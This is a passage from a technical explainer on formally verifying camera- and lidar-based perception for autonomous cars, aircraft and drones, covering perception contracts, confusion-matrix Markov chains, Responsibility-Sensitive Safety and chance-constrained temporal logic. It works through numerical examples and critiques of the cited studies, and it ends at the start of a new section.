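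The result also depends on the controller. If the controller moved the car back by only a fifth of the reported offset, the largest permissible error would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 m, because the car would steer less against the wind. A change to the controller can therefore invalidate a perception requirement.

### Why the proof is not circular

This argument seems circular at first. Engineers have to test perception in every state the car can reach, but those states depend on perception's output. They then use the contract to prove that the car never reaches an unsafe state.

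One solution is to start with a rough estimate that is certain to contain every reachable state. Li and colleagues point out that engineers can use a contract tested on this large set to prove a much stronger result. For example, they could test the camera software for every offset up to 3 m and then prove that a car starting near the centre never drifts farther than 0.8 m.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines the contract on an invariant set, a set that the vehicle never leaves if it starts inside. In the example, this is the set of offsets up to 0.8 m. If the car starts in the set and perception conforms to the contract there, the first reported offset is within 0.6 m of the true offset, so the car is still in the set at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the argument does not depend on how perception performs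 outside the set.

But a single report outside the contract can break this chain. If the car reaches an offset of 0.9 m as a result, the contract does not apply to the next report, and neither the test nor the proof covers what happens afterwards.

### Exact proof, sampled conformance

The two halves of a contract rest on very different evidence. Correctness is a mathematical result about all allowed outputs, given an accurate model of how the vehicle moves. Conformance is also a condition on all outputs, but engineers can test it only on a sample. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate what such a sample shows:

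`p ≥ q − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )`

Here n is the number of sampled outputs, q is the fraction of them that meet the contract, and p is the true fraction under the conditions the sample came from. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose engineers compare 1,000 reported offsets with the truth and find every one within 0.6 m. With δ = 0.001, the inequality gives a lower bound of 94.1 percent on the fraction of all reports that conform. A sharper calculation for a sample without failures raises the bound to 99.3 percent. At ten reports a second, there could still be one report outside the contract about every 14 seconds.

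A report outside the contract does not necessarily cause an accident. If the car is at the centre of the lane and the software reports an offset of 0.7 m, the report breaks the 0.6 m limit, but the car moves only 0.35 m and remains well inside the lane. The proof doesn't apply to that step. With 99 percent conformance, the car could therefore be safe more than 99 percent of the time or less, depending on when the violations occur and whether several occur in a row.

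The sample also has to come from the conditions in which the car will drive, because a contract tested in daylight provides no evidence about perception at night. Li and colleagues list changes in driving conditions as a limitation of their method.

### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

Li and colleagues tested perception contracts on two simulated aircraft, which move in more complicated ways than the lane-keeping cars of earlier studies. The first lands using a camera. Its software finds known points on the runway in each image and calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The approach begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m, and the aircraft has to stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

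In the lane-keeping example, the requirement on the car determined the contract, but Li and colleagues begin with data. Their algorithm, DaRePC, learns what the perception software typically reports in each state, and then how wide a margin contains the chosen share of reports. It calculates every path the aircraft could take with reports inside this margin. If some paths leave the boxes, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions in which perception performs badly, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and repeats the process. It produces a contract and the conditions in which that contract is sufficient.

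The brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun varied. Li and colleagues wanted at least 90 percent of reports to satisfy the contract, with a margin of one percentage point and 99.9 percent confidence. This takes about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions and a contract that 92.4 percent of the sampled reports satisfied.

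Some of the excluded conditions were unexpected. Perception failed in almost normal ambient light when the sun was at certain angles, because glare made the runway too bright for the software to find its points. It worked reliably at the same sun angles in dimmer light. A requirement that only set a minimum brightness would have allowed the glare and excluded some usable conditions.

The second vehicle was a drone that had to fly through a series of gates in varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive to these conditions that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70 percent conformance. They then simulated flights inside and outside the conditions that the algorithm had accepted.

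| | Aircraft landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance in the sample used to build the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm separated good conditions from bad ones well. But the flights do not confirm the safety theorem, which applies only if every report meets the contract. During the 30 landings, about 410 of 30,000 reports fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. One landing left the range of paths the algorithm had calculated, although it stayed inside the boxes. The aircraft landed safely because it tolerated more errors than the contract allowed, and the theorem doesn't establish how many more it can tolerate. Thirty safe flights are also too few to rule out a failure rate of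 several percent.

The stated 90 percent also has a statistical weakness. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if engineers fix the contract before drawing the sample. Li and colleagues fitted the width of their contract to the same samples they used to measure conformance, which tends to overstate the result. A fresh sample from the same conditions would solve this. The simulated flights did provide new data, but successive reports within a flight are not independent.

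For a different set of starting positions, the algorithm found no valid contract and returned a group of positions and lighting conditions as a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from this group were unsafe. This result is easier to trust than the safety result because one unsafe landing disproves safety in the simulator.

### From a report back to the true state

A contract lists the permissible reports for each true state, but a moving car has only the report. An inverse perception contract gives a set of true states that could have produced that report. In the lane-keeping example, a reported offset of 0.5 m means that the true offset is between −0.1 and 1.1 m, provided that perception conforms to the contract. The controller can then choose an action that is safe for every state in the set.

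Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested this on a real quadcopter in a laboratory. The quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high above the pad. A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's position, and most of the perception error arose because this system and the camera were not synchronised. A neural network learned to output an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalised large ellipsoids, because one that filled the room would always contain the pad but would be useless for landing.

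The ellipsoid missed the true position in less than 0.2 percent of the test data. The quadcopter landed safely with the inverse contract but not with a control program that didn't use it. The learned contract closely fitted the particular settings of the perception software, so a team that recalibrates a sensor or retrains a detector will probably need a new one.

Miao and colleagues use the same idea to correct perception while a car is driving. Their software infers a set of possible true states from each report, picks the riskiest and gives it to the controller as the true state. If the vehicle ahead appears to be 30 m away but could be anywhere from 24 to 34 m away, the controller acts on 24 m.

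They tested the method in the simulator CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With the true state from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. When it relied on its camera software, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather and left its lane or hit the other vehicle in the remaining 45. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73 percent) safe. Scenarios took an average of 2.8 percent longer with the correction, so the car was not safe simply because it crawled or stopped.

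The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with the second and 6 of 15 with the third. In all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was at some point outside the inferred set, which violates a condition of the safety theorem. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. Miao and colleagues chose five kinds of extreme weather for the scenarios, so the overall success rate of 73 percent is not an estimate for everyday driving.

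The theorem also requires that an action that is safe in a riskier state be safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for following distance, since braking hard enough at 24 m is also hard enough at 34 m. It fails for steering if risk means distance from the centre of the lane, the measure that Miao and colleagues use in their introductory example. Suppose the lane-keeping software reports an offset of 0, so the true offset may be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 m. The two extremes are equally risky. If the correction picks 0.6 m, the controller moves the car 0.3 m to the left. A car that was really at −0.6 m ends up at −0.9 m, outside its lane, though it would have stayed inside if the report had not been corrected.

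### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A contract needs a safety requirement on the vehicle to start from. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced, provides such requirements for traffic. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a pair. The first part is a condition that the car can check immediately, and the second is a response that avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition still holds. For a car behind another vehicle in the same lane, the condition is a minimum gap of the same form as in Mori and colleagues' relevance test:

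`gap > v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂`

As before, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead. The car's response time is ρ, its greatest acceleration during that time is a, and its braking afterwards is b₁. The vehicle ahead brakes at b₂ at most. If the right-hand side is negative, the minimum gap is zero. RSS uses the formula to determine when the car must brake.

Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b₁ and 8 m/s² for b₂. With these values, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs a minimum gap of 25 m behind a vehicle moving at the same speed and 42 m behind a stationary one.

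The proof covers the worst case, in which the car accelerates throughout its response time while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. Because the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the car does, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the car has stopped. The formula keeps the gap positive at both moments, so the vehicles do not collide in between.

RSS also has to assume that other road users behave responsibly, for example by not cutting in recklessly. No rule could protect a car that other vehicles surround and then drive into.

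Like the emergency-braking formula, the RSS formula refers to the true gap and speeds. If both vehicles travel at 60 km/h and the object list gives a gap of 27 m when the true gap is 23 m, the car does not brake even though RSS requires it to.

### When a wrong class is harmless

Rick Salay, co-author of the framework that separates concept from performance specifications, has worked with colleagues on an extension of RSS to imperfect perception. It counts perception as unsafe if it permits an action that the true scene would forbid. If A stands for the set of actions that RSS permits in a scene, safe perception satisfies:

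`A(perceived scene) ⊆ A(true scene)`

The symbol ⊆ means that every action in the first set is also in the second. The perceived scene can differ from the true one in any way as long as this holds.

Suppose a car needs two seconds to pass a point where someone might cross its path. The safety rule assumes a pedestrian moves at up to 2 m/s and a cyclist at up to 6 m/s, so in those two seconds a pedestrian could cover 4 m and a cyclist 12 m. The car may go only if the person cannot reach its path before the car has passed.

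| Distance from the car's path | Pedestrian reported as cyclist | Cyclist reported as pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Harmless: the car must wait for either | Harmless: the car must wait for either |
| 9 m | Safe, but the car waits unnecessarily | Unsafe: the car goes, although the cyclist could reach its path |
| 15 m | Harmless: the car may go in either case | Harmless: the car may go in either case |

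Only one of the six misclassifications is unsafe, although an ordinary count of confusions between the two classes would treat all six as errors. Whether confusing two kinds of vehicle is unsafe can also depend on the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the rule assumes that a truck brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and a car at up to 8 m/s², the minimum gap at 60 km/h is 19 m behind a truck and 25 m behind a car. Reporting a car as a truck is then unsafe if the gap is between 19 and 25 m, and harmless if it is larger.

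In Tempe, Uber's software reported the pedestrian as a stationary bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. By the same criterion, the dangerous part of this error was reporting the object as stationary, which allowed the car to continue at full speed when it needed to brake. Mistaking the pedestrian for a bicycle would have done little harm if the software had also reported that the object was moving towards the car's lane.

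Like a perception contract, the criterion requires knowing the true scene, so engineers can apply it directly only in tests. While driving, a car could apply it to a set of possible scenes, as with an inverse contract, and take only actions permissible in all of them, which leaves fewer actions as the set grows.

The criterion does not rule out excessive caution. A perception system that reports an obstacle in front of the car in every frame never permits a forbidden action, but the car never moves. On a motorway, sudden braking for an obstacle that does not exist can also cause a rear-end collision, even if the driver behind would be responsible under RSS for following too closely. Engineers therefore need a second requirement that limits how often perception forbids an action that the true scene permits.

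## How do perception error rates become a probability that the car is safe?

A perception contract rules out errors above a certain size, but no detector stays within such a limit in every frame. Engineers can instead measure how often errors occur and calculate the probability that the car still meets its requirement.

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use a confusion matrix to turn perception error rates into a probability that the car is safe. A confusion matrix is a table of how often a detector assigns each possible label to objects of each true class. Machine-learning teams already use these tables to compare detectors.

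### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled data and fill in the confusion matrix.
2. Choose a true scene, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. The matrix gives the probability of each report that the controller might receive in the next frame.
3. For each position and speed of the car, work out where the controller would move it after each report. If several reports lead to the same place, add their probabilities.
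4. Compute the probability that the resulting drive satisfies the requirement.

The third step in symbols is:

`Pr(s, s′) = sum of C(y, x) over all reports y that move the car from s to s′`

Here s and s′ are two states of the car, x is the true class, and C(y, x) is the probability that the detector reports y when the true class is x. The states and the probabilities of moving between them form a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, compute the probability that a Markov chain satisfies a given temporal-logic formula.

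In Badithela and colleagues' example, a car drives along a row of cells towards a crossing. If a pedestrian is waiting, the car must stop in the last cell before the crossing. Otherwise it must not stop there, and it must never stop earlier. The scene does not change and the car knows where the crossing is, so the only errors are misclassifications. Missing an object counts as classifying it as "empty".

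### A crossing with three states

A smaller chain, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. The car is always in one of three states: approaching, stopped at the line, or on the crossing. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the car stops and stays there. If it reports an empty crossing, the car drives on. If it reports an obstacle, such as a bin on the pavement, the car slows and looks again. (The example ignores the distance it covers while slowing.)

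| Report | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: obstacle | Truth: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Obstacle | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Empty | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting, so the requirement is "always not on the crossing". An approaching car stops with probability 0.90, keeps approaching with probability 0.04 and drives onto the crossing with probability 0.06. If P is the probability that an approaching car meets the requirement, then:

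`P = 0.90 + 0.04 × P,   so   P = 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.9375`

The car is safe slightly more often than the detector is right, because an "obstacle" report gives it another chance.

If the object is a bin, the car must not stop at the line. The detector mistakes only 5 percent of obstacles for pedestrians in any one frame, but the car stops for a third of obstacles (0.05 / 0.15). This is because the car looks again after each correct report of an obstacle, and the detector can then mistakenly report a pedestrian.

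Suppose engineers make the detector more sensitive. It reports 96 percent of pedestrians correctly, 2 percent as obstacles and 2 percent as nothing, so the probability of stopping for a pedestrian rises to 98 percent. If the detector also mistakes 15 percent of obstacles for pedestrians, and correct obstacle reports fall to 75 percent, the car stops needlessly for 60 percent of obstacles. Badithela and colleagues likewise conclude that detecting as many pedestrians as possible is not always the best way to satisfy the car's requirements.

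### Matrices by distance and by proposition

A single error rate can hide large differences between situations. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. On 11,108 images, TaxiNet chose the correct position class, out of five, 62 percent of the time. It was right 84 percent of the time for the most common class and 25 percent of the time for the rarest.

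For cars, distance is an obvious source of such differences. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) therefore builds a separate matrix for each distance interval. As the simulated car approaches the crossing, the chain switches to the matrix for the car's current distance.

Their other refinement is a proposition-based matrix, which replaces the object classes with the statements the planner uses. If three pedestrians are waiting 20 m ahead and the detector finds two, an ordinary matrix records two successes and a miss. But the planner's decision depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, so the proposition-based matrix counts the result as correct. In the crossing example, the possible entries are "nothing", "a pedestrian", "an obstacle" and "a pedestrian and an obstacle".

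This can make the detector look better than it is. If one group contains everything between 10 and 20 m from the car in any direction, a detector that finds a pedestrian behind the car but misses one in front still gets the statement "there is a pedestrian" right. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that extends this work, corrects this by dividing each ring around the car into segments about 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a car. The detector must get the statement right in each segment.

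### Two detectors on nuScenes

Badithela and colleagues first tried the refinements with YOLOv3, a camera-based detector, on 85 scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long and labelled every half second. YOLOv3 found only 31 of the 158 labelled pedestrians within 10 m, and the calculated probability of meeting the requirements was around 20 percent. Using separate matrices for each distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds, and proposition-based matrices also raised it. The probability fell at higher speeds because the car had less opportunity to recover from a missed detection.

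These low figures are weak evidence of how well the best detectors of the time performed, because YOLOv3 was trained on a different dataset, used only camera images and had no tracker.

The thesis chapter repeated the exercise with PointPillars, a lidar detector trained for nuScenes, on all 6,019 lidar samples in the dataset's validation set. The chapter's published counts, which include a pedestrian once for each sample they appear in, give the following rates.

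| Distance | Labelled pedestrians | Pedestrians reported correctly | Obstacles and vehicles reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 2,907 | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 8,222 | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 6,887 | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 5,484 | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | None | – | 62% |

Distance made a large difference for obstacles and vehicles but almost none for pedestrians. The detector missed about a third of pedestrians even within 10 m. Some of these misses may be people it found but placed or oriented wrongly, because the comparison with the labels used both position and orientation.

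The choice of matrix changed the calculated safety of the same detector. When a pedestrian was waiting, the calculated probability of stopping correctly was highest with proposition-based matrices for whole rings, lower with proposition-based matrices for segments, and lowest with class-based matrices. In regions 11 to 20 m away that contained only pedestrians, the detector got the proposition right for 74 percent of whole rings but only 65 percent of segments.

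These probabilities were all far below the 99.9999 percent or more that safety engineers often expect. In a separate calculation with random matrices, the probability of stopping correctly came close to 1 only when the detector found more than 99 percent of pedestrians. The nuScenes data are real, but the car, its controller and the crossing existed only in a simple model with cells 1 m long. The experiment therefore measured a real detector's errors but did not test whether the predicted probability of a safe stop was right.

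### Five misses in a row

The Markov chain gives the probability of a sequence as the product of the probabilities of its steps. This assumes that, once the true scene and the state of the car are fixed, an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames, the probability of five successive misses is then 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

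But the cause of a miss, such as a pedestrian's dark clothing, often lasts longer than one frame. If one lasting cause accounts for all the misses, the detector misses the same 10 percent of pedestrians in every frame and never misses the rest, so the probability of five successive misses is 0.1. That is 10,000 times the probability if misses were independent, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

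The Tempe crash is an extreme case, in which the car misclassified the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds. If the car classified her ten times a second and each classification had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the probability of 56 wrong classifications in a row would be 10⁻⁵⁶.

Most real detectors probably lie between the two extremes. The middle row below describes one that never detects 8 percent of pedestrians and misses the rest in about 2 percent of frames. All three rows have an overall miss rate of 10 percent.

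| Pattern of misses | All five frames missed | At least one of five missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.001% | 41% |
| Some pedestrians always missed | 8% | 18% |
| One lasting cause | 10% | 10% |

The controller determines which column matters. If a single detection makes the car brake to a stop, only five misses in a row are dangerous, and assuming that misses are independent greatly overstates the car's safety. If the controller acts on every new report, a single miss can make a braking car speed up again, and the same assumption understates its safety. The controller in the crossing studies responds to each new report without tracking, so their figures could be wrong in either direction.

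Engineers could reduce the error by including the previous report in the state of the chain. Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of pedestrians in the first frame, but in each later frame misses 60 percent of those it missed in the frame before. The probability of five successive misses is then 0.1 × 0.6⁴, or about 1.3 percent. To estimate the 60 percent, engineers need to count how often one miss follows another in recorded sequences, because a confusion matrix doesn't preserve the order of detections. The nuScenes labels are also half a second apart, which is too far to show how errors persist from one tenth of a second to the next.

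### Error rates from limited data

Even when errors are independent, a measured error rate is only an estimate. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each rate with an interval that allows for two kinds of uncertainty.

One source of uncertainty is the limited number of test images. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle in all 300 test images from one distance interval. Its true detection rate could still be lower than 100 percent. If the model has 20 such distance intervals and engineers want 95 percent confidence in all of them together, each one needs 99.75 percent confidence. The Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, the standard calculation that Cleaveland and colleagues use, then puts the average detection rate between 97.8 and 100 percent.

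The other uncertainty is that detection may be harder at the far end of a distance interval than at the near end. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to all the data and measure how much it changes within the interval. If the curve changes by 3 percentage points, they widen the range by 3 points on each side, so its lower end falls to 94.8 percent. Using narrower distance intervals reduces how much the range must be widened, but leaves fewer images in each interval.

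The model checker then considers every combination of rates within these ranges, together with every motion of the car that the model allows, and finds the lowest and highest probability of meeting the requirement. Under the resulting theorem, the car's true probability lies between these two values with the chosen confidence, provided that the widening is at least as large as the real change in detection rate within each distance interval. Cleaveland and colleagues found that this assumption largely held in their studies but left the theory to future work.

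Their first study used an artificial detector with an exactly known detection probability that rose from 18 percent at 50 m to 95 percent at 5 m. A simulated car started 50 m from a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and had to stay more than 5 m away from it. The calculated range contained the true probability of success for every width of distance interval tested, but wide intervals gave very broad ranges. Without the widening step, the method worked only for very narrow intervals.

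The second study used the detector YOLO11 in CARLA, with a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues built their models from 181,000 detection results, collected in 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran the emergency braking system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true probability of a crash between 62 and 70 percent.

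| Model of perception | Did its range contain the measured safety? |
|---|---|
| Plain detection rates, as in the original method | Never |
| Intervals for limited data only | Only with narrow distance intervals |
| Intervals taken from the fitted curve alone | Not with narrow distance intervals |
| Intervals for limited data, widened with the curve | Always |

The failure of the plain rates is the most important result because it shows that a precise calculation can be wrong even when the detector, obstacle and simulator stay the same.

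The success of the full method is weaker evidence, since a wide enough range would contain almost any result. The method also does not account for dependence between frames. The first study could not reveal this problem because the artificial detector made an independent random choice in every frame. In CARLA, each approach produced about 360 results from successive and therefore similar images. The Clopper–Pearson calculation treats these results as independent, so its intervals may be too narrow.

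Like a perception contract, the result applies only to the conditions in the data, so a model built from clear-day images does not account for fog.

### Checking the model in a new environment

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address this gap by combining verification with validation, which here means checking the model against data from the place where the vehicle will operate. They first build a model with intervals for the perception error rates and compute a minimum probability of safety, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do. They then collect new data and calculate how likely the old intervals are to contain the new error rates.

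Suppose the model estimates that the detection rate at distances of 20 to 30 m is between 85 and 95 percent. Before seeing new data, the method treats every possible rate as equally likely. It then uses Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities with each new detection or miss. The score is the resulting probability that the rate is still between 85 and 95 percent.

| New data from 100 images | Probability that the old interval still fits |
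|---|---|
| 90 detections | About 90% |
| 80 detections | About 7% |
| 99 detections | About 4% |

The last row shows that a low score means the environment is different, but not necessarily more dangerous. A detector that has become better than the model assumed also falls outside the interval.

The full guarantee has two probabilities. For example, there might be 90 percent confidence that the model fits the new environment and, if it does, at least a 95 percent probability that the car meets its requirement. Multiplying or averaging the two numbers would hide the difference between uncertainty about whether the model fits and the risk of failure that the model predicts.

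A car model has many states, each with its own score. Peper and colleagues use the median as the score for the whole system rather than the minimum, because states with little new data would lower the minimum. Suppose five distance intervals score 95, 93, 90, 7 and 2 percent. The median is 90 percent even though the model almost certainly fails in two of the intervals, which could be where the car has to start braking. Their theoretical guarantee applies to the most conservative version of the method, not to the median.

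The score reliably separated familiar environments from changed ones in two simulated tests. One was an artificial task of following waypoints, and the other was "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a network estimating its position from images. Neither test used data from a real road, where someone would have to label the foggy images before the score could show whether the model still fits.

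### A maximum error rate for each class and distance

Engineers can also run the calculation backwards, from the required safety of the car to the necessary detection rate. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* does this for the crossing. It samples many possible error rates, calculates the probability of stopping correctly for each and draws a straight line that stays below the results. If TP is the share of pedestrians the detector reports correctly, the probability of stopping is at least 1.58 × TP − 0.622. The example requires a probability of 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d) at a distance of d units from the crossing, for d between 1 and 10. Together these give:

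`TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d,   and never less than 0.6`

| Distance (units) | Required probability of stopping correctly | Minimum detection rate | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 4% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The detector team can test such a requirement without knowing how the controller works. Other classes get their own limits, such as a minimum detection rate of 30 percent for obstacles. But no real car could rely on these numbers, because the example lets the required safety fall to zero at 10 units. The straight line also gives a probability of only 95.8 percent even for a perfect detector, so demanding 99 percent at every distance would require an impossible detection rate of 102 percent.

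The limits apply only to the environment in the model, where the pedestrian stands still and the error rates match those in the test data. They also depend on the planner. In the three-state example, suppose the car must stop for at least 95 percent of pedestrians and the detector reports 4 percent of them as obstacles. The detector can then miss at most 4.8 percent completely. If engineers change the planner so that the car drives on after an "obstacle" report instead of looking again, the maximum allowed miss rate falls to 1 percent.

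## How can a formula be written over beliefs instead of facts?

A miss rate from test data is an average over many scenes, so a Markov chain built from it treats all pedestrians in the same class and distance interval alike. The object list often contains more specific information, such as the standard deviation of 0.3 m and the pedestrian probability of 0.85 in the example entry at the start. But the emergency-braking formula uses only the estimated distance.

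A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the scene, given the sensor data so far. Jha, Raman and colleagues (2018) argue in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* that a requirement on a car with uncertain beliefs must itself contain a probability. They assume Gaussian beliefs, which follow a bell curve that never reaches zero. If the estimated distance is 40 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, there is still a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸ that the true distance is below 10 m. The car therefore cannot satisfy "always at least 10 m" with certainty at any estimated distance.

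Designers have usually avoided the problem by ignoring unlikely events and treating all the others as equally possible. According to Jha and colleagues, this makes the car too cautious and also makes it hard to prove anything about perception and control together. They use a chance constraint instead, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability:

`P( condition ) ≥ 1 − δ`

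Here δ is the acceptable probability of a violation. The idea comes from operations research, and Jha and colleagues cite a 1958 paper on heating oil for it.

### The distance that a probability adds

Take the requirement "the distance is at least 10 m with probability 0.99". On a bell curve, 99 percent of the probability lies above the point 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the requirement becomes:

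`estimated distance ≥ 10 m + 2.33 × standard deviation`

The estimated distance must be at least 12.3 m if its standard deviation is 1 m, and at least 14.7 m if it is 2 m. An estimate of 13 m would satisfy the requirement on a clear day and violate it in fog, if the perception system reports the larger uncertainty in fog. Nobody has to write a separate rule for fog. The car can meet the requirement by keeping farther away or by getting a more precise measurement.

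### Two logics with chance constraints

Jha and colleagues built chance constraints into signal temporal logic and called the result chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL). Sadigh and Kapoor (2016), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, developed a very similar language, PrSTL, at about the same time. Dorsa Sadigh is an author of both papers. Simplified, the two languages share this structure:

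```
condition:  a·x + b ≤ 0
atom:       P( a·x + b ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ
formula:    atoms joined by "not", "and", "or",
            "always", "eventually" and "until"
```

The variable x is the car's state, such as its position and speed. The coefficients a and b come from perception and are uncertain. Each condition describes one side of a straight line, such as the edge of an obstacle. The car is outside the obstacle if it is on the outer side of at least one edge.

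Probabilities appear only in the atoms, while "always", "eventually" and "until" keep their ordinary meanings. Jha and colleagues reason that perception of the scene at any one instant is uncertain, but the order and timing of events come from the car's task, which is not. In either language, one can require the car to stand still until the crossing is clear with probability 0.99. If perception had no uncertainty, both languages would reduce to ordinary STL.

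A formula over beliefs can give different results depending on whether an "or" is inside or outside the probability. In Sadigh and Kapoor's collision formula, the other vehicle must be far enough to the left, right, ahead or behind, and at least one of these four statements must reach the required probability by itself. Suppose a cyclist will pass well to the left with probability 0.5 and well to the right with probability 0.5. The car is safe in either case, but no single statement has a probability above 0.5. C2TL can place the "or" inside the probability, which correctly gives 1. However, Jha and colleagues' method for computing the car's commands then replaces this condition with a stricter one that must hold for one side alone.

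### What "not" means at 70 percent

If the belief gives a pedestrian on the crossing a probability of 0.7, neither "there is a pedestrian" nor "there is no pedestrian" has a probability of at least 0.99. C2TL therefore has two kinds of negation. The logical negation of "there is a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99" is true whenever the probability of a pedestrian is below 0.99. The probabilistic negation is true only if the probability that there is no pedestrian is at least 0.99. PrSTL has only the probabilistic kind.

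The choice can reverse the effect of a safety rule. In logic, "if there is a pedestrian, the car brakes" means "there is no pedestrian, or the car brakes".

| Negation | What the rule requires | Pedestrian with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Brake if a pedestrian is at least 99% likely | The car may drive on |
| Probabilistic | Brake unless the absence of a pedestrian is at least 99% likely | The car must brake |

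A safety engineer almost certainly wants the second version, because with the first, raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 would make the car brake less often.

### From the formula to a steering command

Both papers use their formulas to compute what the car should do, which researchers call controller synthesis. According to Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, this problem is generally undecidable for STL, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Sadigh and Kapoor make it manageable by planning in fixed time steps, over a short horizon and with a simplified model of the vehicle's motion. Their method repeats the following steps:

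1. Update the beliefs with the latest sensor data.
2. Turn each chance constraint into an ordinary constraint with a margin, as in the 12.3 m example.
3. Find the cheapest sequence of commands that satisfies the formula up to the horizon.
4. Carry out the first command and start again.

"And" and "always" only add constraints, which solvers handle efficiently. "Or", "eventually" and "until" require the solver to choose between options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, which can make the problem much slower to solve.

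Sadigh and Kapoor tested PrSTL on a simulated car turning right at a red light while another vehicle approached. The car turned first when the planner treated its estimate of the other vehicle's speed as exact, but waited when the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.4. The required probability was only 0.8. The planner looked ahead 20 steps of 0.1 seconds and assumed that "always" requirements held after that, so it checked them for only two seconds. Each optimisation took less than two seconds on a laptop processor. That limit is 20 times the length of a step, so the result does not show that the method could run fast enough for a real car.

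### Risk per moment and risk per trip

Both languages apply the threshold separately at each moment. The formula `G[ P(distance ≥ 10 m) ≥ 0.99 ]` therefore allows a risk of up to 1 percent at every step, and the risk over a whole drive can be much larger. Over 20 steps at exactly 1 percent each, the total risk depends on how the errors are related.

| Relation between errors | Risk of at least one violation in 20 steps |
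|---|---|
| One lasting error affects every step | 1% |
| Independent errors | 18% |
| Errors never coincide | 20% |

The last row is the worst case. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Allowing a risk of 0.01 / 20 = 0.0005 at each step therefore keeps the total risk over 20 steps to at most 0.01. This requires a margin of 3.29 standard deviations, so with a standard deviation of 1 m the estimated distance must be at least 13.3 m instead of 12.3 m.

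The bound is safe but can require more distance than necessary. If one lasting error causes all the violations, the total risk at 13.3 m is only 0.0005, and 12.3 m would have been enough.

A requirement can also limit the risk over a short window. *SENTIL* (2026) presents a program for monitoring probabilistic temporal logic. In a case study from the paper, a car at a busy junction satisfied an ordinary formula by staying within 0.3 m of its intended path. But the probability of avoiding a collision over the next 10 seconds had fallen to 0.94, below the required 0.99, because the pedestrians' movements were uncertain. The car slowed down and left more room at the side.

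### Spending the risk where it helps

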